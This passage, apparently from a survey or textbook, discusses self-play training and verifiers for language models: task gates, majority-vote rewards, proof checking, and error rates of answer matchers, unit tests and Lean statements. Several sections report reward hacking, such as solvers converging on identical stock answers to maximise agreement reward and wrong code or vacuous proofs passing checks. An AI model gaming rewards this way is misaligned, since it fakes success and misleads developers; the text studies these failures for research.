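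The solver gets a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it fails, it gets the fraction of subtasks it completed, so even a group of attempts that all fail can be informative. Suppose failed attempts at a task with two subtasks complete none of them 50% of the time, one 30% of the time and both 20% of the time. The chance that eight failures all earn the same reward is then 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%. With an accept-or-reject verdict, that chance would be 100%.

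The table gives success rates on three benchmarks. The models had 4 billion parameters for ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), and 30 billion for AppWorld (phone apps). The strongest competing method was a self-play method whose proposer does not learn.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Strongest rival in self-play | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
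| *Explorer-Zero* | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| *Explorer-Zero*, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, the score was 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring. Adding exploration raised it to 45.8%, and adding subtasks as well raised it to 59.7%. Subtasks change both the proposer's tasks and the solver's reward, so the second gain cannot be attributed to partial credit alone. Subtasks helped most on the most complex tasks and inconsistently on simple ones.

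Self-play lasted for 200 steps, and its benefits persisted through another 150 steps of training on human-written tasks. On ScienceWorld, this combination scored almost 14 points higher than training on human-written tasks alone, though some of that gain may come from the 200 extra training steps.

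## Ill-posed problems and missing answer keys

A pass rate tells a developer how often the solver matches the reference, so it means little if the problem has no right answer. Suppose a proposer writes this function and asks for its output on `{"tea": 0.1, "milk": 0.2, "jam": 0.3}`:

```python
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    for name in set(prices):
        total += prices[name]
    return total
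```

The function adds three prices, but Python does not fix the order in which it goes through a set of words. The order depends on a hash, a number computed from each word, and by default Python changes the hashes each time it starts. Order matters because computers round decimal fractions. If tea comes last, the function returns 0.6. In any other order it returns 0.6000000000000001, which Python treats as a different number. An interpreter that runs the program once to produce an answer key records one of the two, and even a solver that understands the program perfectly can only guess which one.

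A filter on answers cannot fix this, because it compares each answer with an arbitrary key. A task gate has to remove the problem before training. A gate that runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ will miss some of these problems. If all six orders are equally likely, the function returns 0.6 a third of the time, so two runs agree with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 5/9. Ten runs would all agree less than 2% of the time.

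Some kinds of task need a filter for ill-posed problems more than others. An impossible programming puzzle wastes attempts but adds nothing to the training set, because no answer passes. When the task is to predict an output, some attempts at an ill-posed problem match the recorded output by luck, and the model trains on them as successes.

### An experiment with the gate removed

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to self-play without a task gate. They used the group-relative update to train Qwen3-4B-Base on output-prediction problems like those in *Absolute Zero*. One model again proposes and solves the problems, and it states the output it expects for each problem it proposes. The gate admits a problem to a pool if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every parseable response enters the pool. The solver makes 16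 attempts at each problem drawn from the pool.

The solver had one of two rewards. The grounded reward is the usual check against the interpreter's output. An attempt's self-consistency reward is the share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer as it does. If 12 attempts give 7 and four give 9, each of the 12 gets 0.75 and each of the four gets 0.25, whichever answer is right.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The grounded version measured the pass rate against the interpreter's output, and the other version measured it against the proposer's stated output.

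Pu and colleagues also ran the experiment in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. One example of an expression is `ADD(x, MUL(y, y))`. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value, so hash order and decimals cannot make the answer ambiguous. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
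|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Self-consistency | Grounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Self-consistency | Own stated output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Grounded | Own stated output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Self-consistency | Grounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Self-consistency | Own stated output | 0.7% | 18% |

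In Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it fell below 1%. The ungated models also collapsed on tests of finding inputs and writing code. In the small language, only the self-consistency solvers collapsed. That test had 150 problems, so its standard error is about four points. The falls to 38% and 18% are therefore clear, but the gated runs' gains of seven to ten points are less certain.

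The grounded solvers' trouble in Python came from the problems. According to Pu and colleagues, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on hash order, how decimals were displayed or side effects, and the reward became uninformative. This does not fully explain the results, because an uninformative reward might be expected to leave accuracy near 14%. The solver may have learned a harmful habit from the bad problems, such as giving a stock answer that happened to match the key for many broken programs.

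### Why agreement favours bad problems

Suppose a solver works carefully through a well-posed problem and gets it right in 12 of 16 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other four. Its self-consistency reward averages 0.58. If it answered "0" every time without reading the program, all 16 attempts would agree and the reward would be 1.

On a well-posed problem, the solver's existing skill works against this shortcut because separate attempts tend to reach the correct output. An ill-posed problem has no correct output, so attempts can agree reliably only by following a convention, and the same convention works on every other problem. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap between the reward and the solver's real accuracy rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver's attempts almost always agreed and were almost always wrong. Ill-posed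 problems then earned more reward than well-posed ones, so the reward could not steer training away from them.

One of those two runs had a proposer graded against the interpreter, and it collapsed sooner than the other. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which let the solver reach agreement fastest, whether or not its answers are correct. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. Perhaps clean problems first make the solver consistent, and ambiguous ones then let its answers become less accurate. But the evidence is a single pair of runs, and in the small language the solver with the better-informed proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other.

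### Loosening the gate

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the bad programs through the gate, using the self-consistency solver and the proposer that relied on its own stated outputs. When 5% of the bad programs got through, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed (67.4% to 66.8%). Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% when 40% did.

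A developer who watched only the average score across several kinds of test problem would have missed this complete collapse on the task the model was practising. With the 40% leak, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that value only when the leak reached 70%.

The share of bad problems in the pool depends on both these leak rates and how often the proposer writes bad problems. If it writes one bad program for every good one, a 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted programs bad. If it writes four bad ones for every good one, 62% are bad. A proposer that gets worse during training can therefore raise the share of bad problems in the pool even if the leak rate stays the same.

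In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict gate. The same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, since Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the older problems. Loosening the gate did not help, because most of the excluded problems were valid but too easy or too hard for the solver.

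### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more than how the loop scores it. But their gate runs every program, so all three stable runs depended on the interpreter, including those with a self-consistency reward. Once the interpreter has produced the output, comparing the solver's answer with it takes almost no compute. The experiment therefore shows that screening problems with a programmatic verifier can be enough to keep a run stable, at least for one 4-billion-parameter model over at most 700 steps, but it does not show that self-play can do without a verifier.

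The reward also made the difference in the small language. Without a gate, grounded solvers stayed near their starting score, while self-consistency solvers collapsed. Pu and colleagues also define the proposer's reward to be highest for a problem that goes unsolved, whereas *Absolute Zero* gives such a problem no reward. Their definition may have encouraged more ill-posed problems than other loops would produce.

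Training with a reward for agreement can collapse even on competition mathematics problems, which are well posed and have answers that do not change between runs. This further weakens the claim that a strict gate is sufficient.

### The majority as an answer key

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) discarded the answer keys to several sets of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempted each problem 32 times. Its most common final answer served as the key, and attempts that gave that answer earned a reward of 1.

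At first this worked well. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on other competitions as one trained with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final score. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's with all three sets.

A majority vote can give mostly correct rewards even when most of its answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an example from *TTRL* (2025), which used the same kind of reward: at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is right, every reward is right. When it is wrong, the only incorrect rewards go to attempts that gave the majority answer, a share m of the total, and to attempts that gave the true answer, a share c. If the published figures are averages over problems, then

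$$0.37 + 0.63\,(1-m-c)=0.92$$

which makes m + c about 0.13. The wrong answers were so scattered that even the most popular one had few votes, and nearly all the others correctly earned nothing.

Even with this accuracy, training can strongly reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose three of 64 attempts share a wrong answer and are rewarded, while the other 61 all give different wrong answers and are not. Then 95% of the rewards are right, but the group-relative update gives each of the three an advantage of 4.51 and each of the others −0.22. The total upward push on the shared wrong answer is therefore as large as the downward push on all the others combined.

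As training makes the solver more consistent, a wrong majority grows and more of the rewards become wrong. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *JURY-RL* how this affects the update. If a share v of the attempts gives the majority answer, each of those attempts has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v) and each of the others has one of −√(v/(1 − v)). When seven of eight attempts agree, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65, so if the eighth was right, the update strongly discourages the only correct attempt.

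On DAPO, accuracy on held-out problems began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, and the collapse coincided with a sudden rise in the reward. By the end, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because answers that are always the same always agree with each other. The same decline appeared on an easier set with longer training. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

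A small set of problems can hide this weakness. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it soon settled on one answer to each. All its rewards were then equal, so it had little left to learn and its accuracy held steady. With a constant supply of new problems, training instead favours a shortcut that works on all of them.

They also tried three remedies:

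- They used a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO to decide when to stop, which kept accuracy close to its peak.
- They took the majority answers once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training was then stable and did about as well as voting afresh at each step.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Even when they chose these by the size of the majority, without any true answers, the model kept improving through three passes.

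The second remedy shows that wrong answers in the key are not enough to cause collapse. A frozen key contains mistakes, but the model cannot change it to match the answers it has started to prefer.

### A proof check on the majority answer

Another option is to keep the vote and check the majority answer with an external verifier. In JURY-RL, the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, and a separate model translates the problem and the majority answer into a formal statement in Lean. A second model checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave the majority answer earn a reward of 1.

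If the system finds no proof of the majority answer, that answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate or prove a correct one. JURY-RL then gives the majority answer a slightly negative reward and rewards the other answers according to how common each is among the non-majority attempts. Suppose four attempts answer A, three answer B and one answers C, with no proof of A. With the paper's settings, the advantages are about −0.02 for A, 0.84 for B and −2.42 for C. Training barely encourages or discourages A and mainly favours B over C. If the split is seven to one, however, the minority answer has an advantage of 2.65, which reverses the effect of a majority vote.

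Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks, which cover code, instruction following and general knowledge as well as mathematics.

| Reward | Qwen3, 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check, no reward if it fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
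| Proof check, majority vote if it fails | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Answer key written by a teacher model | 35.1% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| True answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL performed as well as training on the true answers for all three models. Using the proof check without the fallback reward worked less well, and for the Llama model it did no better than plain voting.

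The method in the fourth row rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so by the paper's own definitions it is identical to plain majority voting. Yet the two methods' scores differ by 7.3 points for the largest model. Chen and colleagues take the fourth row's poor results as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful, but the gap must come from chance, the timing of a collapse or some unreported difference in the set-up. Any of these could also produce the smaller differences in the table.

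The check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so most of the wrong answers it accepted probably came from formal statements that did not match the original problem. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), which uses Lean to choose a final answer at test time, only 0.7% to 1.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. Proofs again helped most where votes were least reliable. They raised the weakest solver's accuracy from 52.9% to as much as 59.8%, but added less than a percentage point for a solver whose majority answers were already correct 94.1% of the time.

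JURY-RL checks only one answer per problem, but each check takes a lot of compute because it uses three outside models with 32 billion parameters each, far more than the models being trained. At first, checking added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, though the added time fell as the system reused earlier verdicts. An answer key written by a teacher model, without proofs, worked about as well for two of the three trained models. Outside help clearly mattered, but the evidence that proofs in particular helped is weaker.

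### Labels for a fifth of the problems

A developer with a limited budget could instead buy true answers to some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong majority answers caused the collapse. Performance stayed stable when they removed the problems with wrong majority answers from training.

They then asked which answers are worth buying. For each problem, they computed the solver's advantages twice, once with the true answer (A) and once with the majority answer (Ã), and measured the distance between the two lists:

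$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2$$

If the majority answer is right, the distance is zero and a label changes nothing. If five of eight attempts share a wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer, the distance is 5.3. If none of the eight attempts is right, the distance is only 2.8, because the true answer cancels a harmful update but there is no correct attempt to reinforce. It is therefore most useful to label problems that the solver sometimes gets right but whose correct answer loses the vote.

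In tests on three Qwen3 models, labelling the problems with the largest distances gave the best results, while labelling random problems did not prevent training from collapsing. Training only on the chosen problems, without any majority-vote answers, also produced strong gains. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a well-chosen set of labelled problems, and the votes may add little.

This selection method is impractical because computing the distance requires the true answer. Wang and colleagues' working version, CARE, uses two small classifiers, one to estimate whether the majority answer is right and the other to estimate the distance. Both learn during training from the solver's internal activity, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers. CARE keeps the majority answers that look reliable, obtains the most valuable labels and drops the remaining problems. Wang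 and colleagues report that, with labels for 20% of the problems, CARE consistently beat majority voting and closed much of the gap to training with every label.

A very inaccurate check can also help if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier that could use software tools was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Giving those answers more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the rest, which left mostly wrong answers, did harm.

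### A frozen model as the verifier

Some questions have neither a program that can check their answers nor a formal statement to prove. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions by searching a collection of about 15 million documents. One model proposes and solves the questions. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the verifier, so its standards stay fixed during training, while those of a majority vote shift.

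The proposer starts from a document, follows links between facts in different documents, and writes a question and a reference answer based on the whole chain. Each question must pass a task gate with four parts. Simple rules check that the proposer searched enough and that its output is complete. The frozen model judges whether the evidence supports the answer. It also tries the question without searching, so that the gate can reject questions the model can answer from memory. The solver makes eight attempts at each remaining question, and the frozen model compares the solver's answers with the reference.

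The verifier's task is much easier than the solver's because the verifier is given the evidence when judging a question and the reference answer when grading an attempt. But the reference answer comes from the model being trained, and no one outside the training loop confirms it.

Training raised the average score on six search benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 51.3% to 62.5% for a 27-billion-parameter one. GPT-5, a different model, graded these tests against the benchmarks' own answers, so the gains cannot come merely from learning what the frozen verifier accepts. The questions also improved. An outside model judged 28.7% of the original 9-billion-parameter model's questions invalid because they gave away the answer or lacked support in the documents. Instructions to build a chain of evidence reduced this to 15.8%, and training reduced it to 6.4%.

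Every version that Tan and colleagues compared used the same gate and the same frozen verifier, so the results do not show how much either contributed. Training also lasted only 20 rounds. The majority-vote rewards on DAPO took hundreds of steps to fail, and the frozen verifier's mistakes could likewise matter more in a longer run, once the solver had time to learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

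## How checkers err, and how often

Ordinary programs also make mistakes when used as verifiers, and even a low error rate can let many wrong answers into a training set. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts at different levels of solver accuracy.

| Attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
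|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but the third row has 99 wrong attempts for every right one. The 2% of wrong attempts that pass therefore outnumber all the right ones. This makes a filter least reliable on hard problems, where developers most want new data.

A check of the whole data set can miss this. If a developer makes 10,000 attempts at problems of the first kind and 10,000 at problems of the third, 94% of all accepted answers are right, because nearly all of them come from the easy problems.

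On hard problems, false positives lower the share of right answers among those accepted more than false negatives do. When only 1% of a model's answers are right, eliminating false negatives would raise that share from 31% to 34%, while halving false positives would raise it to 48%.

The calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to err on every problem, but a program's mistakes tend to cluster, since a weak test accepts the same wrong answer every time. A verifier could also accept 2% of wrong answers on average by accepting every answer to one problem in fifty and no wrong answers to the rest. With 1,000 attempts at each problem and a success rate of 1%, it would still be true that only about 31% of the pooled answers were right. But if the developer kept at most eight answers per problem, as Haluptzok and colleagues did, about 98% would be right, because the problem with the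 faulty check could contribute only eight.

### Sampling until something passes

Suppose a developer makes N attempts at a problem and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that this answer exists and is right:

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. More attempts bring the expression in brackets closer to 1, but they do not change a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. For the problem with a 1% success rate, a is 0.009 and s is 0.0288.

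| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 31% |

After a thousand attempts, the candidates almost certainly include a right answer, but the verifier's output does not distinguish it from the wrong answers that also passed. A developer who keeps every accepted attempt as training data has the same problem, because more sampling produces more data of the same quality.

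In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much imperfect unit tests limit resampling on HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original unit tests, then checked those programs with much larger test suites. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If a stronger model's first attempt is right more often than a weaker model's accepted programs are, the weaker model can't catch up with any number of attempts. Several models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

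Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, which supports the view that errors cluster in certain tasks. If so, the ceiling is very low on some problems and hardly matters on others.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong programs do harm. In one version, a right program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost 4, and finding no acceptable program earned nothing. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Under this scoring, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A solver that has already failed several times is probably facing a hard problem, where an accepted program is less likely to be right. For the same reason, a developer who can check only some training data by hand should start with answers to problems that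 the solver rarely passes.

Experiments with few attempts per problem can fail to show how verifier errors limit the success rate. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most their average rate times the number of attempts, so with four attempts and a 2% rate, the reduction is at most eight percentage points. In a simulation, Iyengar extrapolated a curve from 32 attempts per problem to as many as 8,192. An ordinary power law kept rising and was off by 7.6 points on average, while Iyengar's formula, which includes the verifier's errors, was off by 1.9.

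Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that success with few attempts cannot, in general, predict success with many. Measuring the verifier's errors directly is more informative. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of language models as solvers and verifiers. It estimated from a single round of verdicts how much resampling would help, and this estimate matched the measured benefit much better with ten attempts than with three.

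### Answer matchers

An answer matcher has rules for fractions, units, brackets and so on, and it usually rejects correct answers in forms its rules don't cover. For instance, it may reject 90° when the reference answer is 0.5π, or 180 minutes when the reference answer is 3 hours.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on answers to problems from four mathematics collections. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right, but the matchers rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and about 22% on the hardest collection. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, one matcher rejected 53% of the right answers.

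The first of these figures depends on the solver as well as the matcher. Huang and colleagues took these answers from a strong model, so there were relatively few wrong ones to accept. With a weak solver, the same matcher could accept a set with a larger share of wrong answers. However, Gupta and Joshi cite some direct evidence that matchers rarely accept wrong answers. In a test on MATH-500, a matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

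Rejections are least reliable on easy problems. If a solver is right 90% of the time and the matcher rejects 14% of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, then 56% of the rejected answers are right. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were right. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers and the 14% is a share of right answers, so the two figures are compatible.

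The share of correct answers a matcher accepts depends heavily on how developers configure it. Another audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of common matchers on reference answers rewritten in ways that a program had certified as equivalent. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

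The same audit found a false positive. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so it would have accepted 12,346 for 12,345. A likely cause is a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which makes sense for a measured length but not for a count.

A checker that matches answers perfectly still makes mistakes when its answer key is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases.

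### Unit tests

Unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs. Stroebl and colleagues read ten wrong programs that had passed and found several kinds of gaps in the tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A solution also rounded decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty input, which the tests did not include. A third was correct on small inputs but too slow on large ones.

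In 2023, EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' pass@k scores by as much as 28.9%. Iyengar used the larger suite to calculate the rate at which the original tests accept wrong programs. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

These figures depend on the larger suite being correct, but it also has errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined MBPP, whose tasks average 3.1 original tests and 105.4 additional ones from EvalPlus. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the original tests and collected all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the additional tests. An audit under written rules confirmed that 47.6% of these programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The shares for two other models were 45% and 63%.

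A large part of the apparent false positives may therefore come from the additional tests. Some tasks do not specify what should happen in unusual cases. In one HumanEval task, a program failed because it raised an error when given an empty list, while the tests required it to return an empty list. Either behaviour is defensible from the task description. Zhang did not plan this part of his analysis in advance, so the exact percentages need confirmation, but they are a reason for caution about error rates based only on comparing two test suites.

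Zhang also found a way to locate weak tests that takes little compute. Before training, he drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training. The method requires a second test suite, which many training tasks lack.

Tests for larger software projects have similar gaps. In Gupta and Joshi's audit of SWE-bench Verified, an attacker deliberately looked for wrong repairs that would pass the tests. It found them for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep revising. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, it succeeded on at least 25%. A solver that is trying to fix the bug will probably pass the tests with a wrong repair less often.

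### Tests written by models

When a project has too few tests, a developer can ask a language model for more. To write a test, the model must choose an input and work out the correct output. If it gets the output wrong, the test rejects every correct program.

Mistakes in tests add up because a program must usually pass every test. If each test has a 5% chance of expecting the wrong output, and the mistakes are independent, a suite of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad test. Adding tests catches more wrong programs but also makes it more likely that no correct program can pass.

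In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote new tests to close the gaps that the attacker had used. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the project's own reference repair. A developer with a reference solution can catch such defects by running the new tests on it first. A problem that a model has just invented often has no reference solution, and without one, an impossible test looks the same as a very hard problem.

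### Proof checkers and what the statement says

With proof checkers, the trouble lies mostly in formal statements that do not express what their authors meant. The extreme case is a vacuous specification, which any answer satisfies because its assumptions can never all be true. For example, Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
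```

The theorem states that if n is a natural number below zero, then 2 + 2 = 5. No such n exists, so the proof derives a contradiction from the assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but it doesn't establish anything about the value of 2 + 2.

Vacuous statements are usually harder to spot. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem about a repeating sequence of letters with smallest period N. To express "smallest", the formal version required that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero qualified as a period in Lean. The assumptions contradicted each other, so a solver could prove the theorem without any work on sequences.

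Lean's arithmetic also differs from ordinary arithmetic. Every operation has to return a value, so 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0, so a − b + b is not always a. A translator who writes an ordinary formula with natural numbers may turn a true statement into a false one.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks with programs that look for such hazards. The audit covered 13 published versions with about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, but 398 come with a machine-checked certificate, for example that a statement is unprovable or vacuous. These counts are not error rates, because several versions contain the same problems and one problem can trigger several warnings. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the certified findings, mostly because its files declared unproved statements as axioms, which a solver can cite instead of proving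 anything.

Automatic tools cannot find every mismatch between a formal version and the original problem. One formal version included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the question, which was to find when the two sides are equal. Another was translated from a problem that was itself wrong. The problem's formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

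Language models help only a little with the search for defects. On 92 problems with known defects or corrections, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the defects, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still have to read most of the statements.

Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. After researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two. On ProofNet, by contrast, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and provers solved fewer of these after other researchers repaired them.

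The same gap matters outside benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Harmonic's Aristotle system proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

The checker's software can also fail. Until version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a proof that had passed the normal check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command relies on Lean's compiler as well as its small core, and compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. Lean's developers have since released a stricter tool that forbids such commands.

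### Right answers for wrong reasons

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, and unit tests check only what a program returns, so either can accept a correct result reached by faulty steps. Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose of the check. Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the reward is meant to represent valid reasoning.

How often a solver gets the right answer by luck depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a solver can work out 1% of a set of problems and guesses at random on the rest. If each problem has four options, it guesses right on about a quarter of them, so 4% of its right answers come from real solutions. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the solver guesses right once in a thousand tries, and 91% of its right answers come from real solutions. Actual guesses are better than random because some numbers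 are more common answers than others. Developers can reduce lucky successes by choosing problems with many plausible answers, but this does not help against faulty methods that happen to give the right number, like the dice solution that Bansal and colleagues found.

Code that passes its tests can also be poor in ways the tests don't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules about naming, comments and line length. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger test suite broke these rules more often than correct programs did, so a filter that accepts more incorrect programs also accepts code with worse style.

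A language model can read the reasoning, but it is a much less accurate judge of answers than a matcher. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the matcher accepted no wrong answers, while a model accepted 33.6% of them and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Asking several models does not reliably help. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of the answers had been accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced that share by a quarter, because the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

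### How errors change as the solver improves

Answer matchers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that one matcher recognised an average of 92% of the correct answers from models that write long chains of reasoning, and a larger share of those from weaker models. They attribute the difference to problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the answers to those problems tend to have more complicated forms.

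Unit tests accept a larger share of a stronger solver's mistakes. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose almost in step with the models' accuracy. Weak models often make obvious errors, but a strong model's wrong program may fail on only one rare kind of input.

This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that a weaker model's accepted programs are more often wrong. Suppose Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time. At the rates Iyengar measured, the tests accept 1.5% of Vicuna's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. But Vicuna makes so many more mistakes that about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's. So as a model improves, a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong, even though the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes.

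If a verifier gives a score, a developer can adjust for this by changing the passing score. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, using 19 neural reward models. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than the smaller model's. When he reset the passing score so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine still accepted more of the larger model's, which is no more than chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to change, so a developer would have to write better tests.

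Almost all these comparisons are between different models, and a single model may behave differently as it trains. Zhang tracked the error rate over 400 training steps in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed level in two models and fell in the third. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. These were short runs with small models, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that directly measured how often a stronger solver finds new false positives during training.

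## Training against a faulty checker

When a developer filters a fixed set of attempts, the verifier's mistakes leave a fixed share of wrong answers in the data. In reinforcement learning, the solver changes in response to the verdicts, which can make the mistakes more or less common. Two verifiers with the same error rate can therefore lead to very different results.

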